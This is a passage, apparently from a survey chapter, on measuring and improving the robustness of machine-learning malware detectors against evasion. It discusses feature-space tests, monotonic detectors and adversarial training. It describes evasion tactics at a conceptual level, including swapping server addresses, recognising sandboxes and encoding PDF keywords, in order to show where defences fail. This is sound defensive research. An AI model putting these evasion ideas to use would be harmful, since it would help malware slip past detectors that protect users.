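The real evasion rate is 25 percent, but the tester reports 80 percent. Despite overstating the overall rate, the test counts six programs as robust even though an attacker can get them past the detector.

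The tester now repeats the test with a tighter budget, finds evading vectors for only 5 programs and reports 5 percent. The detector has not changed and no attacker has to respect the budget, so the real figure is still 25 percent.

Improving the detector can have the same effect on the score. If the defender retrains it to recognise every vector in S that nobody can build, the figure under the original budget falls from 80 to 10 percent, even though all 25 real evasions may still work.

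*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes feature-space attacks as only a theoretical upper bound. That is correct if S contains R and the search misses nothing. With the tighter budget, however, the supposed upper bound is 5 percent and the real figure is 25 percent.

A tester who does not know the real figure can still bound it from above and below. Building the 10 working programs shows that at least 10 percent can evade. To get an upper bound, the tester must enlarge S until it contains R and then prove that some programs have no evading vector in the enlarged S. If the proof succeeds for 12 programs, at most 88 percent can evade. The tester can narrow this range of 10 to 88 percent by building more working programs or by finding correct rules that exclude impossible vectors from S.

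### Sec-SVM and the number of changed features

Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, is an example of how measuring robustness by the distance between feature vectors can mislead. Pierazzi and colleagues had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade DREBIN, so by that measure the defence worked.

An attacker adds pieces of code, and each piece can add many features. Suppose evading the ordinary detector takes 5 features, evading the hardened one takes 50, and each piece of code adds 10. The attacker then needs one piece for the ordinary detector and five for the hardened one, and software can insert all five at once. In a test with a budget of 20 features, the ordinary detector would be rated vulnerable and the hardened one robust.

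In the real experiment, the finished apps evaded Sec-SVM as reliably as they evaded DREBIN, and their general statistics were much the same in both cases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by distance in feature space overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

The hardening did hinder the attacker, since more builds failed against Sec-SVM. The general statistics describe the finished app, so they only roughly indicate how much work it took to make.

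Herzog and colleagues compared the two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, again on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results over the 30 months to the end of 2024. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could add up to 100 pieces of code to each malicious app. After the attack, each detector missed all the malware it had previously detected. When the altered malware was also included in the monthly updates, the attack still succeeded on 86 to 90 percent of the malware that Sec-SVM had detected and all the malware that DREBIN had detected.

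They represented these apps by combining the malware's features with the recorded features of 33,280 pieces of code that earlier researchers had extracted from harmless apps. This set S is much closer to R than one based on distance, because it includes the side effects of real code. But they did not build the apps, so S may still contain vectors that nobody can produce, since an app with 100 additions might fail to build or run.

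### Certificates based on what attackers can do

A certificate over a small distance, like a test with a small budget, doesn't cover larger changes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) proposes a distance between the tree structures inside PDF files and trains classifiers that are verifiably robust within it. The distance has to be small to keep false alarms low, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who restructures the file more heavily.

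Monotonic detectors avoid this problem because they limit the direction of a change instead of its size. For such a detector, S contains every vector in which no feature is lower than in the original program. If attackers can only raise features, S contains R no matter how much they raise them.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, started from this premise and selected features to fit it. They call a change admissible if it is easy to make and does not risk breaking the malware. They then checked whether an attacker could easily switch on or off each feature in the 13 categories used by an earlier Windows detector. They dropped features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, and re-coded others.

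| Feature | What an attacker can easily do | How they handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses contacted | Move to another server | Dropped it |
| Imported libraries | Add imports, or load the same library in a different way | Used one column per library, however the program loads it |
| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Start using one, or switch to another | Used one column for all packers |
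| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it | Set the column to 1 when the signature is missing |
| Number of files opened | Open more files | Used a column for each threshold: at least 2, at least 4, at least 8 and so on |

Eight categories remained, with about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. Incer and colleagues tested the detector at five dates, each time training on older scans and testing on the next 40,000. On average, it caught 61.9 percent of the malware with false alarms on 1.0 percent of harmless programs. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6 percent with 0.9 percent false alarms. The two detectors differ in both features and type, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss comes from each.

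Since the guarantee covers only flagged programs, the authors of the other 38.1 percent of malware don't need to change anything.

Incer and colleagues also combined the monotonic detector with the ordinary one and reported malware whenever either did. One combination caught 73 percent of malware at about 1 percent false alarms, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. Its monotonic part caught 56 percent, and no admissible change can hide those programs. Only the ordinary part caught the other 17 percent, so an attacker may be able to hide them. The combined rate of 73 percent does not distinguish between these two groups.

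### Paying less for the guarantee

A monotonic detector loses accuracy because it cannot use a harmless feature as evidence that a program is benign. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, began with a network whose weights could not be negative, then relaxed the restriction to make the network more accurate. But the proof no longer holds once adding some feature can lower the score.

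Restricting only part of a neural network can worsen its performance without stopping attacks. Herzog and colleagues allowed only non-negative weights in the last layer of a network for detecting Android malware. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 37.5 to 17.5 percent, and an attacker with full knowledge still evaded it every time. When they restricted every layer, the attack never succeeded, but the F1 score was only 13.1 percent.

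Their own detector, MalSets, needs the restriction only in its last step. It works as follows:

1. A language model converts the text of each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network turns this list into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value found among the app's features.
4. It adds up the 200 results using weights that cannot be negative.

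If an app's features have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in one position, MalSets keeps the largest, 0.9. Adding fifty harmless features with lower values doesn't change that, and adding a feature with a higher value raises it. In a linear detector, those fifty features could cancel out a suspicious one.

As expected from the proof, none of five attacks that add code got any malware past MalSets. The attack with full knowledge evaded most of the non-monotonic detectors at least 95 percent of the time. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for a detector based on Incer and colleagues' method. Without the restriction in the last step, the same design reached 48.1 percent, so the guarantee still lowers the score by about a fifth.

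The idea also works for detectors that watch programs run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes models in which a new line in a program's activity log can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so harmless activity cannot offset an earlier suspicious action.

### How the premises can fail

The proofs themselves are short and hard to dispute. Their premises are claims about attackers, and these can be wrong.

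The most important premise is that attackers cannot remove features. Microsoft explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. Incer and colleagues accept that malware authors could probably replace an imported function, and claim only that this may not be trivial. Herzog and colleagues say that removal and obfuscation are feasible but do not test them.

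Renaming something also removes a feature, because the old name disappears. Suppose a monotonic detector flags apps that score 2.0 or more. A malicious app scores 2.1: 0.8 for permission to send text messages, 0.7 for a suspicious call and 0.6 for the address of a known server. If its author moves to a new server whose address has no weight, the score falls to 1.5 and the app evades detection. Incer and colleagues dropped network addresses for this reason. MalSets uses every string that DREBIN extracts, including network addresses.

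Attackers can also manipulate features recorded in a sandbox. Incer and colleagues treat file operations as hard to remove because malware needs them, but malware that recognises the sandbox can avoid them until it reaches a victim. A detector on the user's own machine is less exposed to this trick because it is still running when the malware acts.

An attacker can also start from a harmless program, a case that Pierazzi and colleagues left open. Herzog and colleagues partly answer it by showing that if the attacker moves all the features of a flagged program into a harmless one, the result scores at least as high as the flagged program, so the detector flags it too.

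However, the attacker may not need all of them. A harmless messaging app might already have permission to send text messages and score 1.1 with the same invented detector. Adding the other two malicious features raises the score to 2.4, and the detector flags the app. Adding only the suspicious call raises it to 1.8, which is below the threshold. If that call is enough to send messages to expensive numbers, the attacker has a working malicious app that evades detection. The score rose, as monotonicity requires, but no proof guarantees that it will reach the threshold.

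### Why the feature map matters as much as the classifier

The proof by Gimenez and colleagues requires both the classifier and the feature map to be monotonic. Their experiments show what happens when only the classifier is monotonic. They attacked 200 detected malicious programs with eight methods, allowing each method 60 seconds per program. The table gives the percentage of programs that no method got past the detector. It also gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

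| Model | AUC, 40 selected features | Not evaded, 40 selected features | AUC, EMBER features | Not evaded, EMBER features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0 | 100 | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 | 92.7 | 73.5 |

With the EMBER features, the monotonic models were easier to evade than the ordinary ones. A monotonic classifier offers no guarantee against evasion when its feature values can decrease, as EMBER's shares of byte values can.

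With the 40 selected features, three models had zero evasions among 200 programs, but only the two monotonic models are proven robust. The ordinary neural network has only been tested against eight attacks. Its result is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5 percent against those attacks, and a ninth attack might do better. The proofs for the monotonic models assume that the attacker lacks the source code, and these models have a much lower AUC.

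Gimenez and colleagues consider the best compromise to be a random forest with the selected features, although it has no proof of robustness. It had an AUC of 94.6 percent and resisted the attacks on 98.5 percent of the programs. That may be a sensible choice for a product, but the attacks still succeeded on 3 of the 200 programs, with one minute per attack.

They also prove a converse. If a detector is robust against a set of changes, some re-coding of its features makes it monotonic. The proof orders feature vectors by the robust detector's own score, so it does not help anyone who lacks a robust detector find the right features.

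Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT, the network they propose for learning features, is robust if the possible changes to the feature vector form a finite set and the system knows all of them during training. This premise is demanding because adding the same text to a short file and a long one changes their byte shares by different amounts, so a list of known changes is unlikely to be complete. ERDALT had 1,033 altered programs to learn from. In the tests, it resisted the attacks on 96.0 percent of programs, with an AUC of 93.0 percent.

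### Feature-space tests as a first check

Tests on feature vectors are still worth running first because they take little computing time. Pierazzi and colleagues found that changing the code took most of the time in their experiment, while searching for useful features took almost none. All four configurations needed about a month of computing. Herzog and colleagues, who worked only with recorded effects on features, could run five attacks on 18 detectors over 30 months of apps. Rullo gives the same reason for generating training data as vectors instead of programs, because each working variant has to pass a check that it still runs and does its job.

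A tester can also use a search that takes little compute to choose which programs to build. In the example of 100 programs, the tester could begin with the 80 that have evading vectors. The tester should also try some of the other 20, because six of them can evade through vectors outside S.

Such a test can find mistakes in a defence that is supposed to have a proof. If adding features gets a program past a monotonic detector, either the software has a bug or some feature does not behave as the detector's designers assumed. Herzog and colleagues found zero evasions, which is useful evidence against such mistakes, but the guarantee comes from the proof.

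The feature-vector test is less reliable for comparing detectors. Suppose attacks evade detector A 80 percent of the time in S and 25 percent in reality, and evade detector B 40 percent of the time in S and 35 percent in reality. The test ranks B as more robust, although B is easier to evade in reality. A tester can guard against this by building programs for a random sample of the malware and checking whether the two detectors rank in the same order.

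### What a paper has to report

Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers who design an attack to state all four problem-space constraints. A claim about robustness to real attacks needs some further information:

- what the attacker knows about the detector, whether they have the source code, and whether they may start from a harmless object;
- which features the test may change, in which direction and how far, and what would stop a real attacker from going further;
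- whether the researchers extracted the features again from the finished object, so that side effects count;
- how many objects the detector flagged at first, and how many of those had an evading vector, became a finished object, evaded the detector and still did their work;
- how long the search ran and how many queries it used;
- which share of the objects has a proof of robustness, separately from the share that the attack merely failed to alter successfully;
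- the detection rate and false alarms without an attack, at the same threshold.

The counts should all start from the same group of objects, so that readers can see how many attempts failed at each stage.

A proof should also be dated, because its assumptions about what attackers can do may stop being true. Gimenez and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on updating the analysis as attackers gain new abilities. If a new tool can remove imported functions from finished programs, the certificate for a detector that relies on the number of imports no longer holds, even though the detector hasn't changed.

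A tester who follows this list for the 100 programs would report evading vectors for 80, working evasive programs for 10 and no proof for the other 90. These results support the claim that at least 10 percent of the flagged programs can evade the detector, but not a claim of 80 percent evasion or 20 percent robustness.

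## Whether training on unrealistic examples protects against real ones

Defenders can also train a detector on altered feature vectors. Adversarial hardening needs many attacked examples, and real ones take a long time to build. If training on feature vectors that match no possible object also protected a model against real attacks, defenders would not need to build real examples.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For each, they hardened one copy of a model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both copies with a realistic attack. The table shows how long each attack took to produce one example.

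| Data | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Time relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MOEVA | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

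AIMED alters Windows programs and runs each one in a sandbox to check that it still works. It needs about 19 hours to produce 1,500 examples, while PGD needs 3 seconds. MOEVA only searches for feature vectors that obey the known rules, but it took almost as long as AIMED, so attacking them is not always fast.

These times don't include the engineering work. PGD is available in standard software libraries, but MOEVA needs an expert to write down the rules, and AIMED needs an isolated machine that the malware cannot escape.

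### Different results for text, botnets and malware

The text models classified film reviews, tweets and news. DeepWordBug, the unrealistic attack, changes single letters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4 percent of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3 percent of TextFooler's.

Training on misspellings helped a little against TextFooler. For film reviews, the unhardened model classified 5.5 percent of TextFooler's examples correctly. Training on misspellings raised this to 9.3 percent, and training on TextFooler's own examples raised it to 17.7 percent. For offensive tweets, the three figures were 11.6, 19.2 and 43.2 percent. Training on TextFooler's examples also helped against PWWS, an attack the researchers had not used in training. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 4 percentage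 points.

In the botnet experiments, the researchers trained neural networks on examples from either PGD or FENCE, which updates linked columns together. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the data's rules, and none of PGD's did. The table shows each model's AUC and the share of FENCE's examples it classified correctly.

| Botnet | AUC: no hardening | AUC: PGD training | AUC: FENCE training | Resists FENCE: no hardening | Resists FENCE: either training |
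|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Rbot | 63.5 | 63.5 | 59.6 | 84.9 | 100 |
| Virut | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 100 |

PGD training protected as well as FENCE training and did less harm to ordinary detection. Most of the evidence comes from Neris, where a good detector went from no resistance to complete resistance. The other two detectors were weak before the training, and FENCE already failed against them most of the time. The resistance figures also exclude botnet traffic that the models miss without any attack.

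FENCE, the only realistic attack in these tests, also edits feature vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues count it as realistic because its design allows someone to convert the edited vectors back into traffic, but they did not send any such traffic. PGD and FENCE both follow the model's gradient, so training on one may help against the other more than it would against an attack that searches differently.

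The malware detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. The researchers altered 1,500 malicious programs or their feature vectors, added the results to the training data and retrained the forest once.

| Examples added to the training data | Ordinary accuracy (%) | AIMED's programs detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| MOEVA without rules | 90.71 | 75.35 |
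| MOEVA with rules | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

The gain from PGD is about six of the roughly 1,070 test programs. Training on MOEVA's rows, which obeyed all the known rules, did not help at all, while training on PGD's botnet rows, which broke the rules, gave full protection. Obeying the known rules is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a row to be useful in training.

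Using more unrealistic examples did not help either. Raising their number from 1,500 to 6,000 left the malware results flat, and training the text models on misspellings for four times as long never matched training on TextFooler's examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they never will. That goes further than their evidence, because they tried only 6,000, and PGD could produce about 34 million in the time AIMED takes to produce 1,500. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a larger number would help.

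### Do direction and size explain the difference?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing how the attacks move the feature vector. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-number detector, PGD changed the features by (−0.15, +0.15). A real edit that only adds strings might change them by (0, +0.20). The cosine similarity of these two changes is 0.71.

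They also measure how far each attack moves an example, relative to the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. A value of 0.5 means the attack moved the example half that distance.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Size: unrealistic attack | Size: realistic attack | Protection from unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
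| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

The malware result fits this explanation well, because AIMED moved examples in a different direction and about 2,000 times as far as PGD did. But direction and size do not explain why the botnet models gained more than the text models. Protection was only partial for text, where the two attacks matched closely in both respects, but complete for Neris and Virut, where FENCE's changes were about four times the size of PGD's. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet attacks "similarly aggressive" because the differences, 0.37 and 0.41, are small in absolute terms.

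TextFooler's examples were spread more widely than the misspellings, so training on misspellings left some regions uncovered. PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same column, which records the bytes sent from port 443. If that column is the main way past the detector, PGD can find it without applying any rules. In the malware data, AIMED changed 266 features in every example, many of them related to imported functions, whereas MOEVA changed mostly byte frequencies.

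The three experiments also differ in ways unrelated to realism. The researchers attacked the botnet models afresh throughout training but retrained the malware forest only once. PGD needs gradients, which a forest lacks, so they ran it on a separate neural network and gave the resulting rows to the forest. Rows that fooled the network may not have fooled the forest. That possible mismatch doesn't explain MOEVA's failure, since MOEVA needs no gradients.

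### Features the attacker has to keep

Feature-space training did better on malicious PDF files. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened four detectors by repeatedly attacking them, adding the evasions to the training data and retraining. They generated realistic examples with EvadeML, a genetic-programming attack by Xu and colleagues that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF. They generated unrealistic examples by changing one feature at a time to lower the malware score, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

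Training on unrealistic examples gave only moderate protection for two of the detectors. The training was then repeated with conserved features held fixed. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. For example, a malicious PDF may need the entry that runs a script when someone opens the file.

SL2013 and Hidost classify a PDF by its structure, recording which paths through the file's tree of objects are present. PDFRate uses the file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. Tong and colleagues also tested a version of PDFRate that records only whether each value is zero. For each detector, the table shows how many of 100 malicious files EvadeML failed to get past it.

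| Detector | No hardening | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on altered rows | Altered rows with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

Training on unrestricted changes to the rows was enough to protect PDFRate, which uses numerical features, against real attacks. Protecting the structural detectors required the conserved features, but there were only 8 of these out of 6,087 features for SL2013 and 7 out of 961 for Hidost.

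A hypothetical example shows why fixing so few features might matter. Suppose an attack on the row switches off the column for the script. The row now describes a harmless file, but the training data still labels it malicious. The detector learns to flag some harmless files and learns little about malicious files that keep the script and change something else.

The effect on ordinary detection is consistent with this. Unrestricted training on altered rows kept the AUC at around 99 percent, but Hidost then caught noticeably less malware at false-alarm rates below 1 percent, where a detector that scans millions of files has to work. When training kept the conserved features fixed, the AUC was above 99.9 percent for SL2013 and about 99.8 percent for Hidost, close to those of the original detectors.

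Conserved features are hard to find by choosing those that best separate malicious from harmless files. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Some conserved features, such as the entry for a document's pages, are common in harmless files too. Holding every JavaScript-related feature fixed, as an expert might, worked perfectly for SL2013 but gave Hidost 53 percent robustness, less than holding none fixed.

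The method covers only yes-or-no features, and Tong and colleagues suspect that conserved features are harder to define for continuous ones.

### Cheap rows that follow real changes

Another way to avoid building programs is to work out how each real change to a program affects the detector's input, then apply only those effects. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did this for the commercial antivirus model that reads a report of a program's behaviour in a sandbox. Each sandbox run takes 150 seconds, and they estimate that hardening the model with real programs would have taken about 7 years, whereas editing the reports directly took 45 hours.

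They allowed only edits to the report that someone with the finished program, but not its source code, could cause. An edit could add any kind of entry, such as a file or a system command, and could replace any kind except calls to Windows functions, but it could not remove anything. If an edit renamed a file, the new name had to appear everywhere in the report.

A reinforcement-learning agent chose the edits, learning by trial and error which ones earned a reward. The researchers alternated 15 times between training the agent to evade the model and retraining the model on the agent's reports. They then trained a new agent from scratch to test the final model.

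| Training | Evasions with up to 1,000 edits (%) | Evasions with up to 2,000 edits (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Gradient-based | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
| Agent's reports | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |

These limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. As in the experiment with AIMED, training on gradient-based examples hardly helped a malware detector, while training on examples based on possible changes helped a great deal.

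The zero comes from a narrow test. The malware came from three families and ran without a network connection. The new agent could use only the kinds of edit that the model had trained on. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked by hand that such edits work on real programs, but only for a handful of runs. They also proved that the best possible agent's success rate measures the model's robustness exactly, but nobody knows whether the trained agent was the best possible.

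In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to Android. Their agent adds pieces of code from harmless apps to malware and decides when to submit the result to the detector. The pieces come from earlier studies, including one by Bostani and colleagues on adversarial training. McFadden's team, like Herzog's, applied each piece's known effects to the feature vectors without building the apps.

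The REPLICANT attack trains against a substitute detector and gets only a "malicious" or "harmless" label from the real one. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, it evaded detection for 78.8 percent of the malware within 20 submissions. With the same pieces of code, the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues reached 65.2 percent and choosing pieces at random reached 59.4 percent, so much of the attack's strength comes from the pieces themselves. These rates cover only malware that all seven detectors caught before the attack.

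To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues trained a new agent in each of 15 rounds, gave it full access to the detector and added every evasion it found to the training data. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with the greedy method. The table gives averages over the seven detectors. Before hardening, the average F1 score in the first month was 80.4 percent.

| Hardened with | Evasions by REPLICANT (%) | Evasions by the greedy method (%) | F1 score in the first month (%) |
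|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 | 74.8 |
| Greedy method | 62.4 | 35.6 | 77.3 |

Both kinds of training used the same pieces of code, so their examples were equally realistic. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the agent's examples, since the greedy method keeps choosing the same few pieces while the agent tries many combinations as it learns.

The training that protected better also reduced ordinary detection more. The F1 score of Sec-SVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8 percent. One detector, HCC, was also less well protected than the averages suggest. The greedy method still evaded it 51.2 percent of the time after it was trained with REPLICANT.

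### Attacks that the training left out

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, training on AIMED protected against AIMED, but they did not test a second realistic attack. Tong and colleagues tested their hardened PDF detectors against five further attacks, although not every attack applied to every detector. They found that training on one realistic attack can leave a detector vulnerable to other realistic attacks.

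One of them, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose features to add. It evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML every time, but never evaded those trained on altered rows with conserved features fixed. Tong and colleagues did not build the PDF files for this attack, but they treat it as realistic because someone could add the corresponding objects to a file.

Another attack produced real files by writing keywords such as "JavaScript" in a numerical code that PDF readers decode but PDFRate's feature extraction did not. This hid the conserved features, and a detector that used only those features missed every file. The numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML caught 30 percent. The versions trained on altered rows caught 98 to 100 percent, apparently because they also used other features.

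Training on altered rows may have protected more broadly because the search that made them could change any feature that was not fixed, while EvadeML produced only the kinds of file its search found. This explanation is consistent with REPLICANT's advantage over the greedy method.

Variety does not help enough when attackers gain new ways to change a program. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of their pieces of code. REPLICANT evaded these detectors 8.7 percent of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3 percent when it could use all the pieces. Detectors hardened with the greedy method did even worse, with evasion rising from 49.5 to 96.1 percent.

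Ordinary updates can also undo the protection. Over three years, McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps and tested them with agents trained against the original detectors.

| Detector | Average F1 score over three years (%) | Evasions with full access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2 |
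| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Hardening, then updates that include new attacked examples | 49.0 | 0.6 |

The low evasion rates in this table depend on the agents being out of date. A new agent trained against the hardened detectors evaded them 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the old agents.

### When cheap examples can replace real ones

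Training on unrealistic examples is most likely to protect against real attacks when the examples change the same features a real attack would. PGD's examples did so for Neris, because PGD and the real attack both relied mainly on one column. They did not for Windows malware, where AIMED changed hundreds of features together. A defender cannot tell whether the examples change the right features from the share of rows that obey the rules, and needs at least a few real examples for comparison.

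AIMED takes about 75 minutes to generate 100 real examples. The defender can extract their features and see which columns changed, in which direction and by how much. If the unrealistic examples leave out some of these changes, generating more unrealistic examples is unlikely to help.

The defender should also keep the features that the malware needs unchanged. If the defender knows how real changes affect the feature vector, as with the Android code, they can combine those effects without building every program. The training examples should include many combinations, because a detector trained on the few changes an attacker favours may fail against other combinations of the same changes.

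Even then, the training covers only the changes the defender knows about. To test the hardened detector, the defender should run a new search against it and try a real attack that was not used in training.
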